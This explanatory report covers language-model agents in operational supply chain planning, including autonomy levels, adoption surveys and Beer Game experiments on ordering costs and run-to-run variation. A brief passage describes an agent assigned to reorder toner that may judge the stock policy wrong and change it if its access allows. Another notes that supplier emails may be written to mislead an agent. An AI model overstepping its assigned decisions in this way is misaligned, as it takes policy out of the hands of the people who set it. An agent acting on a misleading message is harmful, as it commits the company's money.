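# Language model agents in operational planning: how they fail and where they need human oversight

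## What does it mean for a language model agent to make an operational decision?

Operational planning means making the frequent, short-term decisions that keep an organisation running, such as how much stock to reorder, which order to ship first and who works the Saturday shift. Companies have long left some of these decisions to software that follows fixed rules. More recently, they have begun to leave some to large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model can act on a decision, for example by ordering stock, only once a developer connects it to the company's software and runs it in a loop. In each pass through the loop, the model reads the state of a system, chooses an action, carries it out through the software and reads the result. A model run this way is usually called an agent.

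### Operational, tactical and strategic decisions

Planners sort decisions by how far ahead they look. Strategic planning looks several years ahead and covers production capacity, the distribution network and the choice of suppliers, according to *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025). Tactical planning covers a season to a year. Operational planning has the shortest range, and its forecasts look hours to a few weeks ahead, according to *Big Data–Supply Chain Management Framework for Forecasting* (2023). The boundaries between these levels aren't strict. *SPORD* (2026) classes the choice of which goods to stock in each warehouse at JD.com, one of China's largest online retailers, as tactical, even though planners revise it every week or month.

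A steadier test for an operational decision is whether it takes the existing plan or policy as given. In *Periodic Freight Demand Estimation for Large-scale Tactical Planning* (2021), a freight carrier fixes a tactical plan and repeats it every week. Its operational decisions only adjust the flow of goods through that plan as actual demand comes in. Similarly, the target stock level for an item is a policy, and ordering enough to get back to that level is an operational decision. Gibson (2026), in *Supply chain autonomous planning will see gradual growth*, reports that the consultancy Gartner draws a similar line, counting replenishment and order prioritisation as routine operational decisions and network design and inventory policy as strategic ones. Nothing inside a language model enforces that line, so an agent assigned to reorder printer toner can also conclude that the target stock level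 is wrong and, if its access allows, change it.

### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. It has no connection of its own to a stock database, so developers describe a set of tools in the text it reads: each tool's name, what the tool does and what information it needs. The model "never runs anything on its own", in the words of Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a developer guide from the company that makes Claude. The cycle runs like this:

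1. The company's program sends the model its instructions, the list of tools and the current situation, for instance an alert that an item is running low.
2. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its fields. A stock query might hold the tool's name and an item number.
3. The program carries out the operation.
4. The program sends the result back to the model, along with everything that came before it.
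5. The model replies with another tool call, which takes the cycle back to step 3, or with a closing answer, which normally ends it.

OpenAI's *Function calling* describes essentially the same flow for OpenAI's models. In both cases, the model's only information about today's stock is the text returned in step 4, so if the database holds a wrong count, the model works from that count. The ordinary software that runs between the tool call and its execution can refuse a request, cap it or hold it until a person agrees.

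Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* lists four components of an agent: the model, its tools, a harness (the instructions and guardrails around the model), and an environment (where the agent runs and the files and systems it can reach). Two companies can therefore run the same model and have agents with very different powers. For example, an agent without a tool for placing orders can read a low-stock alert and draft a purchase order, but it can't place the order.

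### One purchase order, from alert to delivery

Gartner (2025) illustrates the first stage of supply chain agents with a procurement agent that buys supplies based on stock levels, projected demand and market conditions. Suppose a company runs one for toner cartridges. It sells 40 a day, its usual supplier delivers in five days, and it keeps 100 in reserve. Its planning software therefore raises an alert when the inventory position (stock on hand plus stock on order minus unfilled orders) falls below 40 × 5 + 100 = 300. One morning the warehouse holds 220 cartridges, another 80 are due the next day, and customers are waiting for 20. The inventory position is 220 + 80 − 20 = 280, so the software raises an alert.

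With a standard rule, the order-up-to policy, the company could calculate the order in one step, as the quantity that raises its inventory position to a fixed target. If the company wants enough stock to cover ten days' sales beyond the five-day delivery time, the target is 40 × 15 + 100 = 700, and the order to the usual supplier is 700 − 280 = 420.

The agent queries the system of record, the company's authoritative database of stock, orders and payments. It calls a forecasting program, which returns a forecast of 40 cartridges a day. It then searches the purchasing inbox and finds a message from the usual supplier warning that deliveries will take nine days this month. At 40 a day, the 280 cartridges in stock will last seven days, so ordering only from this supplier would leave the shelf empty for two days. A second approved supplier still delivers in five days but charges 12% more. With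 nine-day delivery, the target rises to 40 × 19 + 100 = 860 cartridges and the total order to 580. The agent decides to order 100 from the faster supplier to cover the gap and 480 from the usual one. It writes two tool calls, the purchasing software sends the orders, and the agent receives confirmation numbers. Five days later, the company's program starts the agent again to check the first delivery against the order and write to the supplier if any cartridges are missing.

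| Step | The decision | Under a fixed rule | With this agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Whether to act now | Rule | The same rule |
| Stock query | Which records to read | Rule, always the same fields | Language model |
| Forecast | Expected daily sales | Forecasting software | Forecasting software, though the language model can disregard the figure |
| Supplier | Who gets the order | A person, in advance | Language model, from a list that a person approved |
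| Quantity | How many to buy | Rule: 420 | Language model: 580, in two orders |
| Order | Whether to commit the money | Rule | Language model or a person, depending on the agent's autonomy |
| Follow-up | What to do about a short delivery | A person | Language model, until it hands the case to a person |

A manager would look at the quantity, but the stock query matters more than it seems to. No rule required the agent to open the inbox. If it had skipped that step, it would probably have ordered 420 cartridges from a supplier that could not deliver in time, and the order would have looked normal.

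### Recommending, acting after approval, acting under supervision, acting alone

Whether the orders go out without human review is a separate question from how the agent arrives at 580. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and they name five levels after the user's role at each: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Such scales long predate language models, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for the remote control of undersea equipment. In purchasing, four arrangements cover most cases.

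In the most cautious arrangement, the agent recommends an order and a person places it. JD.com's planning assistant works roughly this way. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLM-Based Agents for Intelligent Supply Chain Planning*, tested it on real replenishment decisions, where it analysed data and proposed plans to the company's planners. Weekly time spent on data processing and analysis fell by about 40%, and the stock fulfilment rate rose by 2–3%. These are before-and-after figures from a team of mostly JD.com staff, and the paper describes no comparison group, so some of the gain may have other causes.

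When an agent acts after approval, it prepares the tool call and the software holds the call until a person approves it. Anthropic's products let users set each type of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so a buyer could let the agent read stock levels without asking but still approve every order. Feng and colleagues' approver level is looser, since the agent stops only when it is stuck or when an action is consequential enough to need approval.

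Under supervision, the agent places orders within set limits while people watch and can step in. Programmers seem to move towards this arrangement as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

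At Feng and colleagues' observer level, the agent acts alone, and the user can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. Most agents in use are not fully autonomous, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks. How much autonomy an agent should have for a given decision depends largely on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it.

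*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent's authority, the set of decisions it may make, from its autonomy, how independently it makes them in practice. An agent that may buy only toner, up to $500 at a time, without supervision has little authority but a great deal of autonomy. One that may buy anything but needs a signature for every purchase has broad authority and little autonomy. A company that calls its agent "autonomous" therefore tells an outsider very little unless it also says which decisions the agent may make.

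### What older software already did

Reorder-point rules already place orders without human involvement and without causing alarm. In *Will bots take over the supply chain?*, Xu, Mak and Brintrup (2021) classified earlier supply chain automation by how far-reaching its decisions were. The lowest level covered processes such as data entry and electronic negotiation with suppliers, and the next covered operational work such as coordinating production schedules and stock levels. Most of the research they reviewed concerned these two levels. They noted that software could be equally sophisticated at any level. Large retailers combine fixed rules with optimisation software, which searches for the best plan under stated constraints.

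Such software needs input in a form that its designers foresaw. Trumpler and colleagues write that older supply chain agents relied on handcrafted decision rules, structured data and predefined communication protocols. A system like that cannot use a supplier's email about late deliveries until a person reads it and types a new delivery time into the right field. Gieger and Metzger (2026), in *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience*, observe that people still spend a great deal of effort transferring information between systems. They expect agents to cut the time between detecting a problem and acting on it from days to minutes. Metzger heads industry AI at SAP, which sells business software, so the forecast is not disinterested, but the two also warn that a poorly governed system can make wrong decisions faster and at greater scale. An agent can read the supplier's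 email itself, but the email may be mistaken or written to mislead it.

An agent also writes its own list of steps and revises it as it works, whereas a planning program runs the steps its programmers laid down. Qi and colleagues describe how an agent handled a request for the November sales plan of JD.com's computer department, a task that looks further ahead than reordering but works the same way. The agent fetched the department's standard procedure, drew up three tasks, wrote a database query covering two years of sales and site traffic, wrote code to analyse the results, and updated the task list after each step. It proposed a sales target of about 120 million yuan, 15% up on the previous period, and a 150% increase in the holiday promotion budget to reach it. The example shows no calculation behind either percentage. Developers can limit this freedom, as JD.com's did by having the agent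 build its analysis code from four basic operations. The agent can also call forecasting functions that the company had already validated.

An agent's decisions can also vary between runs. Given an inventory position of 280, the order-up-to rule orders 420 every time. A language model typically draws each successive piece of text from a range of likely ones, so the same alert can lead to different replies. In a loop, the differences build on each other, because a run that opens the inbox first has different text to work from at every later step. One good order from an agent is therefore weaker evidence about the next than one good order from a fixed rule. Long and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, tested agents in a simulated supply chain and found them efficient on average but unreliable, with occasional orders that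 led to high total costs. A fixed rule also makes mistakes (it would have sent all 420 to the late supplier), but it makes the same one each time, and an engineer who finds it can fix it.

### How far adoption has gone

Published figures on adoption differ more than tenfold, mainly because they count different things. In the most cautious, which Gibson reported in October 2026, the consultancy Gartner predicts that by 2030 only 5% of organisations that automate some of their supply chain planning will make at least 10% of their planning decisions autonomously. In late 2025, Gartner surveyed 243 senior leaders at organisations with annual revenue of at least $500 million, and 83% had already spent $3 million or more on planning automation, so a lack of money is evidently not the obstacle.

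In April, Gartner (2026) also predicted that 60% of enterprises using supply chain management software would have adopted agentic features by 2030, up from 5% in 2025. This is compatible with the first forecast, because a company can switch on an agentic feature and use it only for recommendations. If both predictions hold, most buyers will do roughly that. Gartner's (2026) March prediction that companies would resolve 60% of supply chain disruptions without human intervention by 2031 is harder to reconcile with the first forecast. Executives' expectations are higher still. In a survey of 469 chief executives and senior leaders that Gartner (2026) published in May, eight in ten expected "autonomous business" to be the dominant form of business by 2030.

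Survey data from warehouses suggests faster uptake. Maritime Logistics Professional's *Study Finds AI Likely to Make More Than 25% of Warehouse Operational* (2026) reports on a November 2026 study in which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Mecalux, a warehouse systems supplier, surveyed nearly 2,000 supply chain and warehousing professionals in 21 countries. About 56% said their organisation used agentic AI at large scale or had fully integrated it. About three in four applications had been at their current stage for less than a year, and only 36% of the agentic ones had significant gains that were quantified and documented.

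In the same study, agents can move inventory without human approval in 51% of agentic use cases and correct data in 42%, but can make commitments to customers in only 22% and financial decisions in 12%. Moving a pallet to another aisle costs little and is easy to reverse. The toner order commits money to an outside party, which puts it closer to the 12% than to the 51%. The type of decision also explains some of the gap between this study and Gartner's forecast, which concerns planning decisions. The warehouse study asked about day-to-day warehouse work, where 57% of organisations expect AI to handle over 25% of decisions on its own by 2028. The rest of the gap probably comes from who answered and how loosely people use the word "agentic". A pilot can count as adoption in one survey and not in another, and pilots often stall. EconoTimes' *GS1 US Survey Finds 41% Struggle to Scale Supply-Chain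 Technology* reported in November 2026 on a poll of 500 supply chain professionals for the standards body GS1 US, in which 41% said their organisations could test new technology of any kind but struggled to extend it across operations.

Usage records don't rely on self-description, but they have other limits. Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls that its customers' agents made in late 2025 and early 2026. Nearly half were for software engineering, and no other field, including e-commerce, accounted for more than a few percent. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. Claude classified each call from its text, and Anthropic can see little of the systems that its customers build around the model, so an order that appears to involve no person may still need a buyer's approval.

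## How well, and how consistently, do agents order stock?

Most evidence on how agents order stock comes from simulated supply chains, where researchers can replay the same weeks of demand and add up what each order costs. The usual simulation is the Beer Game, a classroom exercise that Jay Forrester developed in the 1950s to explain production swings at General Electric.

### The Beer Game and the bullwhip effect

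Four players each run one company in a supply chain that goes from a retailer through a wholesaler and a distributor to a factory. Every week the retailer, wholesaler and distributor decide how many cases of beer to order from the next company up the chain, and the factory decides how many to brew. A case in stock usually costs its owner 0.50 a week. A case that a player owes but cannot ship goes into the backlog and costs 1.00 a week. Orders take a week or two to reach the next company, and the beer takes about two more to arrive. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the players may not talk to each other.

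Suppose customers start buying 8 cases of beer a week instead of 4. The retailer's stock runs down, so it orders 12 to catch up. The wholesaler sees demand triple, takes this for a trend and orders 20. By the time the change reaches the factory, a modest rise in sales looks like a boom, and some weeks later the whole chain has too much beer. Researchers call this growth in order swings the bullwhip effect. They measure it by dividing the variance of one tier's orders by the variance of the orders it receives, or of customer demand. A ratio above 1 means the swings have grown.

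Some causes of the bullwhip effect are ordinary business practices, such as ordering in large batches or buying extra during a price promotion. Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, recount that Croson and Donohue removed these causes from the beer game in 2006 and still found the effect. An experiment that John Sterman published in 1989 provides part of the explanation. On average, his players gave beer they had ordered but not yet received about a third of the weight they gave beer on the shelf, so they kept ordering.

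### One order, worked through

The order-up-to policy guards against this mistake because stock on order is part of its formula. Take a shop that sells 8 cases a week, orders once a week and waits two weeks for delivery. Today's order has to see the shop through until next week's order arrives, so the target covers three weeks of demand plus a safety stock, here 6 cases:

target = (2 + 1) × 8 + 6 = 30

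The shop has 6 cases on hand, 16 on order and 4 that customers are waiting for. Its inventory position is 6 + 16 − 4 = 18, and it orders 30 − 18 = 12.

An agent that leaves out the stock on order calculates a position of 6 − 4 = 2 and orders 28 cases. The shelf looks just as empty for the next two weeks because that order is still on its way, so the agent orders 28 in each of those weeks too. Over the three weeks it orders 84 cases, where the policy would have ordered 12, then 8, then 8. If customers keep buying 8 a week, the shop will hold 62 cases by the sixth week, nearly eight weeks' sales, and its supplier will have seen orders jump from 8 to 28 and then fall to zero.

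A formula can also set the safety stock. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) uses a common version, z × σ × √(L + 1), in which σ is the standard deviation of demand in one period and L is the delivery time. The factor z is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p / (p + h), where p is the cost of a shortage and h is the cost of holding stock. With the Beer Game's costs, that probability is 1 / 1.5, or two thirds, so the cheapest policy runs short about a third of the time, which a cautious buyer may find hard to accept.

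### Agents against student teams

Long and colleagues put agents running on the same model in all four positions and compared their costs with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played the same game. *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, a December 2025 article by Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues in Harvard Business Review, reported savings of up to 67%. The fuller paper of May 2026 raises that to 80%. The student teams' average cost in 20-week games was 3,207, compared with 652 for agents using the best combination of model and settings.

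The choice of model had the largest effect. Agents running on GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, ran up costs of 7,093, more than twice the student average. With GPT-5 mini, a newer model trained to reason step by step before it answers, costs were 70% lower, at 2,142. Costs fell by 82% between two generations of Meta's Llama models. The article's explanation is that the newer models often applied an order-up-to policy without being told to, while the older ones often gave no coherent reason for their orders. Two other models, Microsoft's Phi-4 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, failed to state their order in the required format in more than a quarter of cases.

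Long and colleagues also tested which information to give the agents. They added an orchestrator, an agent that could see the whole chain and passed on selected information but placed no orders. When it shared only the current week's customer demand, costs fell for every model, by 18% for GPT-5 mini and 38% for GPT-4o mini. A five-week history with an analysis of volatility cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 69%, but the stronger models did worse with it than with the current week's demand alone. Data on inventory position and stock on order brought little benefit and often made the bullwhip worse. This is surprising, because an order-up-to policy needs these figures, and it suggests that some of the models couldn't use the right information when they had it.

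Rewording the instructions gave less predictable results. Long and colleagues told agents to minimise "the weighted average of backlog and holding costs" instead of total costs. This cut costs by 44% for GPT-4o mini and 33% for GPT-4.1 mini. They describe the effect on stronger models as negligible, but their cost table does not support this. Llama 4 Maverick's cost fell by 15%, GPT-5 mini's rose by 22% and a small Qwen model's rose by 70%, from 728 to 1,236. Some of this may be chance, because costs vary a great deal between runs, but a 70% rise is hard to attribute to chance. A company that changes a sentence in its agent's instructions would be wise to test the agent again.

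The budget cap was the simplest intervention. Software limited the agents' total spending to twice total customer demand, so an agent facing an empty shelf could not place an enormous order. The cap cut Llama 4 Maverick's costs by 41%, GPT-4o mini's by 39% and GPT-5 mini's by 25%. The simulation supplied total demand in advance, but a company would have to forecast it, and a cap set too low would stop the agent from responding to a real surge in demand.

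The paper gives two figures, 3% and 22%, for the cap's effect on Qwen-3 4B, a small open model from Alibaba. They seem to come from games of different lengths. The 3% matches the 20-week results, where the cost fell from 728 to 708, and the 22% comes from 25-week games, in which a bad order has more time to do damage. The model may differ too, because the cost table lists the 20-week results under Qwen2.5 3B Instruct. It uses the same name for the cost of 652 on which the headline 80% saving is based, so it is unclear which of the two models achieved that saving.

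The student average of 3,207 is also a weak benchmark, because four of the eleven teams that Long and colleagues counted had costs between about 4,700 and 8,800, which raised the mean. (They left out a twelfth team, whose cost was 208,920.) The median team's cost was 1,735. GPT-5 mini's average of 2,142 is a third below the student mean, yet seven of the eleven teams beat it. The small Qwen model's average of 728 beat every team but one. However, these teams were undergraduates playing a classroom game, and a company's alternative to an agent is a professional planner with planning software.

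### Thirty identical games

An average doesn't show how much an agent's results vary, so Long and colleagues ran the 25-week game 30 times with each model, keeping the demand, instructions and rules the same. They report the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the cost divided by its mean.

| Model | Mean cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
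| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with budget cap | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
| Qwen-3 4B after training on costs | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

With GPT-5 mini, the worst game cost more than twice the average one, although nothing outside the model had changed. Student teams differed from each other even more, with a coefficient of variation of about 90% in the 20-week games. But those teams were made up of different people, while a company that installs an agent expects it to behave consistently from day to day. An agent can also be consistent and still order badly: GPT-4o mini varied least in the 20-week games, at 13%, but its costs were more than twice the students' average.

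The variation was not spread evenly over the chain. In Qwen-3 4B's 30 runs, the retailer's orders in a given week were almost the same from run to run, the wholesaler's differed more, and the distributor's and factory's differed most. Long and colleagues call this agent bullwhip. The ordinary bullwhip effect concerns swings from week to week within one game, while agent bullwhip concerns differences between repeated games in the same week. The measure is a ratio of variances:

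Ψ = variance across runs of this tier's order in week t ÷ variance across runs of the order from the tier below in week t

Agent bullwhip occurs when Ψ is above 1. It can also build up over time, when a tier's orders differ more between runs than they did the week before. The invented figures below show three runs of the same week.

| Tier | Run A | Run B | Run C | Variance across runs | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
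| Retailer | 7 | 8 | 9 | 0.67 | – |
| Wholesaler | 6 | 8 | 10 | 2.67 | 4 |
| Distributor | 2 | 8 | 14 | 24 | 9 |

The distributor orders seven times as much in run C as in run A, even though the customers are the same. A manager who looked only at averages would miss this, because every tier orders 8 on average.

When demand also varies, the total variance of an order has two parts. The demand-driven part is the variance of the average order across different courses of demand. The decision-driven part is the variance that remains between runs with the same demand. For example, a wholesaler might order 6 and 10 in two runs with calm demand, and 12 and 20 in two runs with busy demand. The averages are 8 and 16, so the demand-driven variance is 16. The variance is 4 within the calm pair and 16 within the busy pair, so the decision-driven variance is their average, 10. The total is 26, and better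 forecasts or smoother demand can reduce only the demand-driven part. Long and colleagues isolated the decision-driven part by holding customer demand at exactly 4 cases every week. The orders still spread out up the chain and over time.

Their mathematical model explains why small differences grow. In it, each tier follows an order-up-to policy with a target that wobbles a little at random. If a retailer sets its target one case too high this week, it orders one case too many now and one too few next week, and the wholesaler treats both as news about demand. Each further tier multiplies the variance by at least

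Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² / (2 − λ)

where θ is the number of weeks the target covers and λ is the weight that the forecast gives to the latest order. With θ = 3 and λ = 0.2, Γ is 2.6. If every tier's target wobbles with a variance of 1, the variance of orders is at least 2 at the retailer and about 56 at the factory. The model is a simplification (it even allows negative orders), and language models don't follow its formula. It does show that a chain can turn a slight inconsistency in each agent into a large one at the factory.

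A common remedy for inconsistent answers is to ask the model many times and take the most frequent one. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and with 100 samples for every order and still found large differences between runs. Voting reduces random variation around a model's usual answer, but it doesn't help when the usual answer is wrong. Suppose that in the shop described above, 55 of 100 samples leave out the stock on order and give 28 cases, while 45 give the correct answer of 12. The vote then returns 28. In another run, with one more case on the shelf, most samples may count the stock on order, and the vote returns the correct answer, which is now 11. Long and colleagues conclude that the models lack a stable ordering policy. They point to errors that can appear across all the samples, such as reacting too strongly to backlog and neglecting stock on order.

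### Training on realised costs

If the policy is at fault, training should help more than voting. Long and colleagues trained Qwen-3 4B with Group Relative Policy Optimization. The model plays a group of games, and software compares the costs that followed each order with those in the group's other games. An update then makes the orders followed by lower costs more likely. All four tiers share one model during training, so it learns from every position in the chain. Afterwards, each tier runs its own copy, with access only to its own stock and orders.

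Training cut the mean cost from 1,585 to 952 and halved the coefficient of variation, from 26% to 13%. The most expensive of the trained model's 30 games cost 1,353, less than the untrained model's average. No order exceeded 100 cases, even without a budget cap, and adding the cap brought only small further gains. The improvement also carried over from the randomly varying demand used in training to the standard Beer Game pattern used in the test, where demand is 4 cases for a few weeks and then rises permanently to 8.

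In a real supply chain, the four tiers are often separate companies that don't share their accounts. Long and colleagues therefore trained four separate models, each on its own tier's holding and backlog costs. Supply chain costs were higher with these models than with the untrained one, and extreme orders still appeared in the later weeks. A tier can lower its own costs in ways that raise its neighbours' costs, for instance by ordering heavily after a shortage and leaving its supplier with the backlog.

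The cause is less certain than this explanation suggests, because the paper describes the shared training in two ways. It attributes the success to training on costs across the whole system, but it also states that the main results come from a version that rewarded each tier for its own costs from the current week onwards. If so, the shared and separate models had similar rewards, and the shared model may have done better because it pooled the experience of all four tiers. Each separate model also has to learn while its three partners keep changing. A company that wants to copy the method might therefore need only pooled experience, or it might also need its partners' costs. In either case, it needs a model whose parameters it can change, which rules out GPT models and others available only through their developer's service.

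### Against a plain order-up-to policy

Long and colleagues compare agents with students and with other agents, but not with a plain order-up-to policy, although they say the better models use one. A company that already has replenishment software needs that comparison, because the policy costs almost nothing to run.

Joo and colleagues compared agents with an order-up-to policy in November 2026, using newer models. Their supply chain has four tiers, daily orders and demand between 0 and 8 units a day, and the agents know the demand distribution. The order-up-to policy, a one-line calculation, used the target stocks that had produced the lowest cost in 400 simulated demand sequences. On ten further sequences with no disruption, its average cost was 593. The chain run by GPT-6.1 Terra cost 4% more, GPT-6.2 Sol 16% more, Claude Opus 5.5 44% more and Claude Sonnet 5.5 77% more. A formula that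 imitates Sterman's human players cost 1,284, more than any of the four models.

The Claude chains cost more mainly because they held more stock. The bullwhip effect doesn't explain the difference, since in normal conditions all four models' orders swung less than customer demand at every tier. The cheapest policy in this game runs short about a third of the time, so holding extra stock to avoid shortages raises costs. The gap might narrow for a company that loses customers whenever a shelf is empty, because it would weigh shortages more heavily. The agents also ran at a low reasoning effort with a single set of instructions, so the percentages are little guide to what these models could do at their best.

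The experiment mainly tested what agents do with information that a fixed rule can't read. A typhoon approaches the port through which the chain imports its goods. On day 11 a warning gives a 50% chance of a three-day closure, and four days later an update raises it to 70% or lowers it to 30%. A modest response can save money. An order-up-to policy that raised only the importer's target, by half the expected shortage, cut costs by 7.8 units on average. With the warning, average costs rose for every chain of agents, by 17 units for Terra, 26 for Sol, 62 for Opus and 169 for Sonnet, though only the rises for Opus and Sonnet were clearly more than chance.

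The agents that lost the most ordered too much, and at the wrong stages of the supply chain. Retailers and wholesalers stocked up although the port does not supply them directly, and in Sonnet's chain this drained the importer's stock when it could not be replenished. Sonnet's importer also ordered more while the port was shut. The toner agent in the earlier example benefited from reading a supplier's email about late deliveries, but here four models read a truthful warning and did either no better or much worse than a rule that ignored it. Reading such messages helps only if the agent also changes its order by the right amount.

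*MANGO Arena* is a less favourable test for both the agents and the rule. Amar (2026) built it from a classroom factory game in which unfilled orders are lost instead of joining a backlog. Three small models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, each ran a four-company chain for twelve periods, with and without a fire at the supplier's plant. In five of the six combinations of model and condition, the whole chain scored lower than it did under either of two simple rules, an order-up-to policy and a rule that passes on exactly the order it receives. DeepSeek and Luna ordered nothing in 39% to 60% of their decisions and then placed several large orders in a burst, even though there was no charge for placing an order.

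Amar's order-up-to policy also produced a strong bullwhip. Its orders varied about six times as much as customer demand at the retailer and 41 times as much at the supplier, whereas the ratios in Joo and colleagues' chain stayed between 1.06 and 1.19. The two policies treat forecasts differently. Joo and colleagues fixed the target in advance because they knew the distribution of demand. Amar's policy revised its forecast every period, so each busy period both used up stock and raised the target. Most companies don't know the true distribution and have to forecast, so they are closer to Amar's version. A claim that an agent beats an order-up-to policy therefore means little without a description of the policy. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) compares its agents with an order-up-to policy as the floor and, as the upper reference, a program that knows how disruptions develop and tests its options against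 about 200 simulated futures every week.

All of these supply chains are much simpler than a real one. They carry one product in a straight line from factory to shop, and the agents receive correct stock figures. A retail planner handles thousands of products that compete for the same trucks and shelves, and the stock records may be wrong. The games are probably too easy on agents in this respect. But they may also put agents at a disadvantage against fixed rules, which work best when demand follows a known pattern and nothing unexpected happens.

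### Short-sighted ordering

Whether agents repeat the human mistake of neglecting stock on order depends on the model, but all four models tested in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) made it. Jiang, Hong and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1 and two stronger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, running each arrangement 32 times for 20 periods. Order variance rose by 74–82% as orders moved up the chain, although demand followed a stable pattern. The researchers also estimated how much an agent reduced its order for each extra unit on the shelf and for each extra unit on its way. A buyer who counts stock on order properly reduces the order equally in both cases, but in every arrangement the agents reduced it less for units on their way.

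The reasoning models made the same mistake, but their costs were lower. A chain run entirely by DeepSeek-R1 cost 487, compared with 751 for DeepSeek-V3, and a GPT-5 chain cost 567, compared with 642 for GPT-4.1. The newer models in Joo and colleagues' experiment, except Sonnet, seem to have improved further. Terra gave stock on order 69–90% of the weight it gave stock on the shelf, Opus 52–84% and Sol 47–80%. Sonnet's wholesaler gave stock on order only 13% of that weight and its importer 27%, while its factory and retailer ordered more when more stock was already on its way. Sonnet's chain was also the most expensive of the four, with or without a typhoon warning.

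Joo and colleagues' agents saw the total on order every day, along with their stock and backlog. Long and colleagues' published sample instructions list the last order and the last delivery, but include the stock on order only as an option. An agent without that total would have to reconstruct it from past orders, so missing information may explain some of the neglect of stock on order in those games. The instructions also name the game as the "Beer Distribution Game", which textbooks have discussed for decades. Joo and colleagues left the name out so that the models could not simply recall advice about it.

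Jiang and colleagues also found that upgrading a single upstream agent to a reasoning model lowered that tier's own cost but raised the cost of the whole chain. They call the agents self-interested, but each agent was instructed to minimise its own costs and decide solely on local information, which explains at least part of this behaviour. Once the agents could see stock and backlog at every tier, order variance fell and the conflict between individual and chain costs disappeared. But the agents were also instructed to make "globally optimal decisions" in that condition, so the improvement may owe as much to the new goal as to the data. This might help explain why Long and colleagues found little benefit in sharing similar figures.

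Companies rarely open their stock records to a whole supply chain. In a separate experiment in *LLM-based Agents in Supply Chain Games*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) let only two neighbouring tiers share information, and this helped almost as much as full sharing. How steadily the agents ordered again depended on the model. DeepSeek-V3.1 ordered more steadily than Qwen 2.5, which ordered more steadily than a small Llama model in nearly every condition. When two better agents that shared information joined a chain of Llama agents, the chain's orders became about as steady as those of a chain run entirely by Qwen.

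The most favourable results come from a 2025 study, *A New Behavioral Experimental Paradigm*, in which agents quickly settled into rational and stable ordering. Agents with a risk-averse profile tended to keep as much stock as possible, while neutral and risk-seeking agents behaved much like those with no profile. The stable ordering need not contradict the other results, because orders can settle within each game but at different levels from one game to the next.

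### How many runs a test needs

Runs differ so much that a small test can easily mislead. Amar replayed some games with the same model, instructions and customer demand. In one pair of games with GPT-6 Luna, the supplier's orders varied 8 times as much as customer demand in the first run and 134 times as much in the second. Judging by the first set of runs alone, the fire seemed to make almost no difference to the swings in the factory's orders, while judging by the second alone, it seemed to multiply them by about six.

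Some of the apparent behaviour came from failed calls rather than the models' decisions. In the first round, 22 of DeepSeek's 288 calls and 8 of Luna's failed, some because Luna's account had hit its limit on requests per minute. The simulation recorded each failure as an order of zero, which inflated the measured swings. Ordering software that handled failures this way would leave a shelf empty and log the failure as a decision not to buy.

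The 30-run results suggest how many games a test needs. With a coefficient of variation of 45%, as for GPT-5 mini, the average of 30 games has a standard error of about 8%. With three games the standard error is about 26%, too large to distinguish a good agent from one whose costs are a quarter higher. A company that tests an agent in one warehouse for one season has only one run, which is even less reliable than three.

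## Should an agent work out the plan itself or call an optimiser?

In most of the Beer Game experiments, the language model worked out each order itself. Developers can instead give the model an ordering rule or similar past cases to work from. They can also have the model describe the problem and leave the calculation to an optimiser, which is software that finds the best plan under given constraints. Agents make mistakes in all three designs, but a plan that breaks a constraint is much easier to detect than a badly described problem.

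### The model chooses the plan

*ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 200 problems larger than ordering one product, such as choosing a source for each customer order or assigning staff to shifts. The models received all the data and constraints and had to return a finished plan without using an optimiser. The best model, GPT-5.2 Pro, produced a feasible plan (one that breaks no constraint) in 65% of cases. 30.5% of its plans were both feasible and within 0.1% of the best possible result.

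The feasible plans averaged between 89% and 96% of the optimum, depending on the model. The models had more trouble satisfying all the constraints at once. On average, 79% of order fulfilment plans were feasible, but fewer than 1% of plans for dividing hours among a crew were, because rules on coverage, workload and qualifications all restrict the same hours. These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones would probably do better. A company that has written its constraints into a checking program can at least reject an infeasible plan before anyone acts on it.

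### The model follows a rule or consults past cases

Yoshizato, Shimizu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Systems for Supply Chains*, tested whether giving agents an explicit rule helps. They simulated a four-company supply chain for twelve periods, with agents running on o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The instructions explained the order of events in each period and an order-up-to policy with safety stock. Customer demand was constant, rising or falling, and the agents were given the demand for every period in advance. The four companies were identical in some scenarios and had different delivery times, prices and starting stocks in others.

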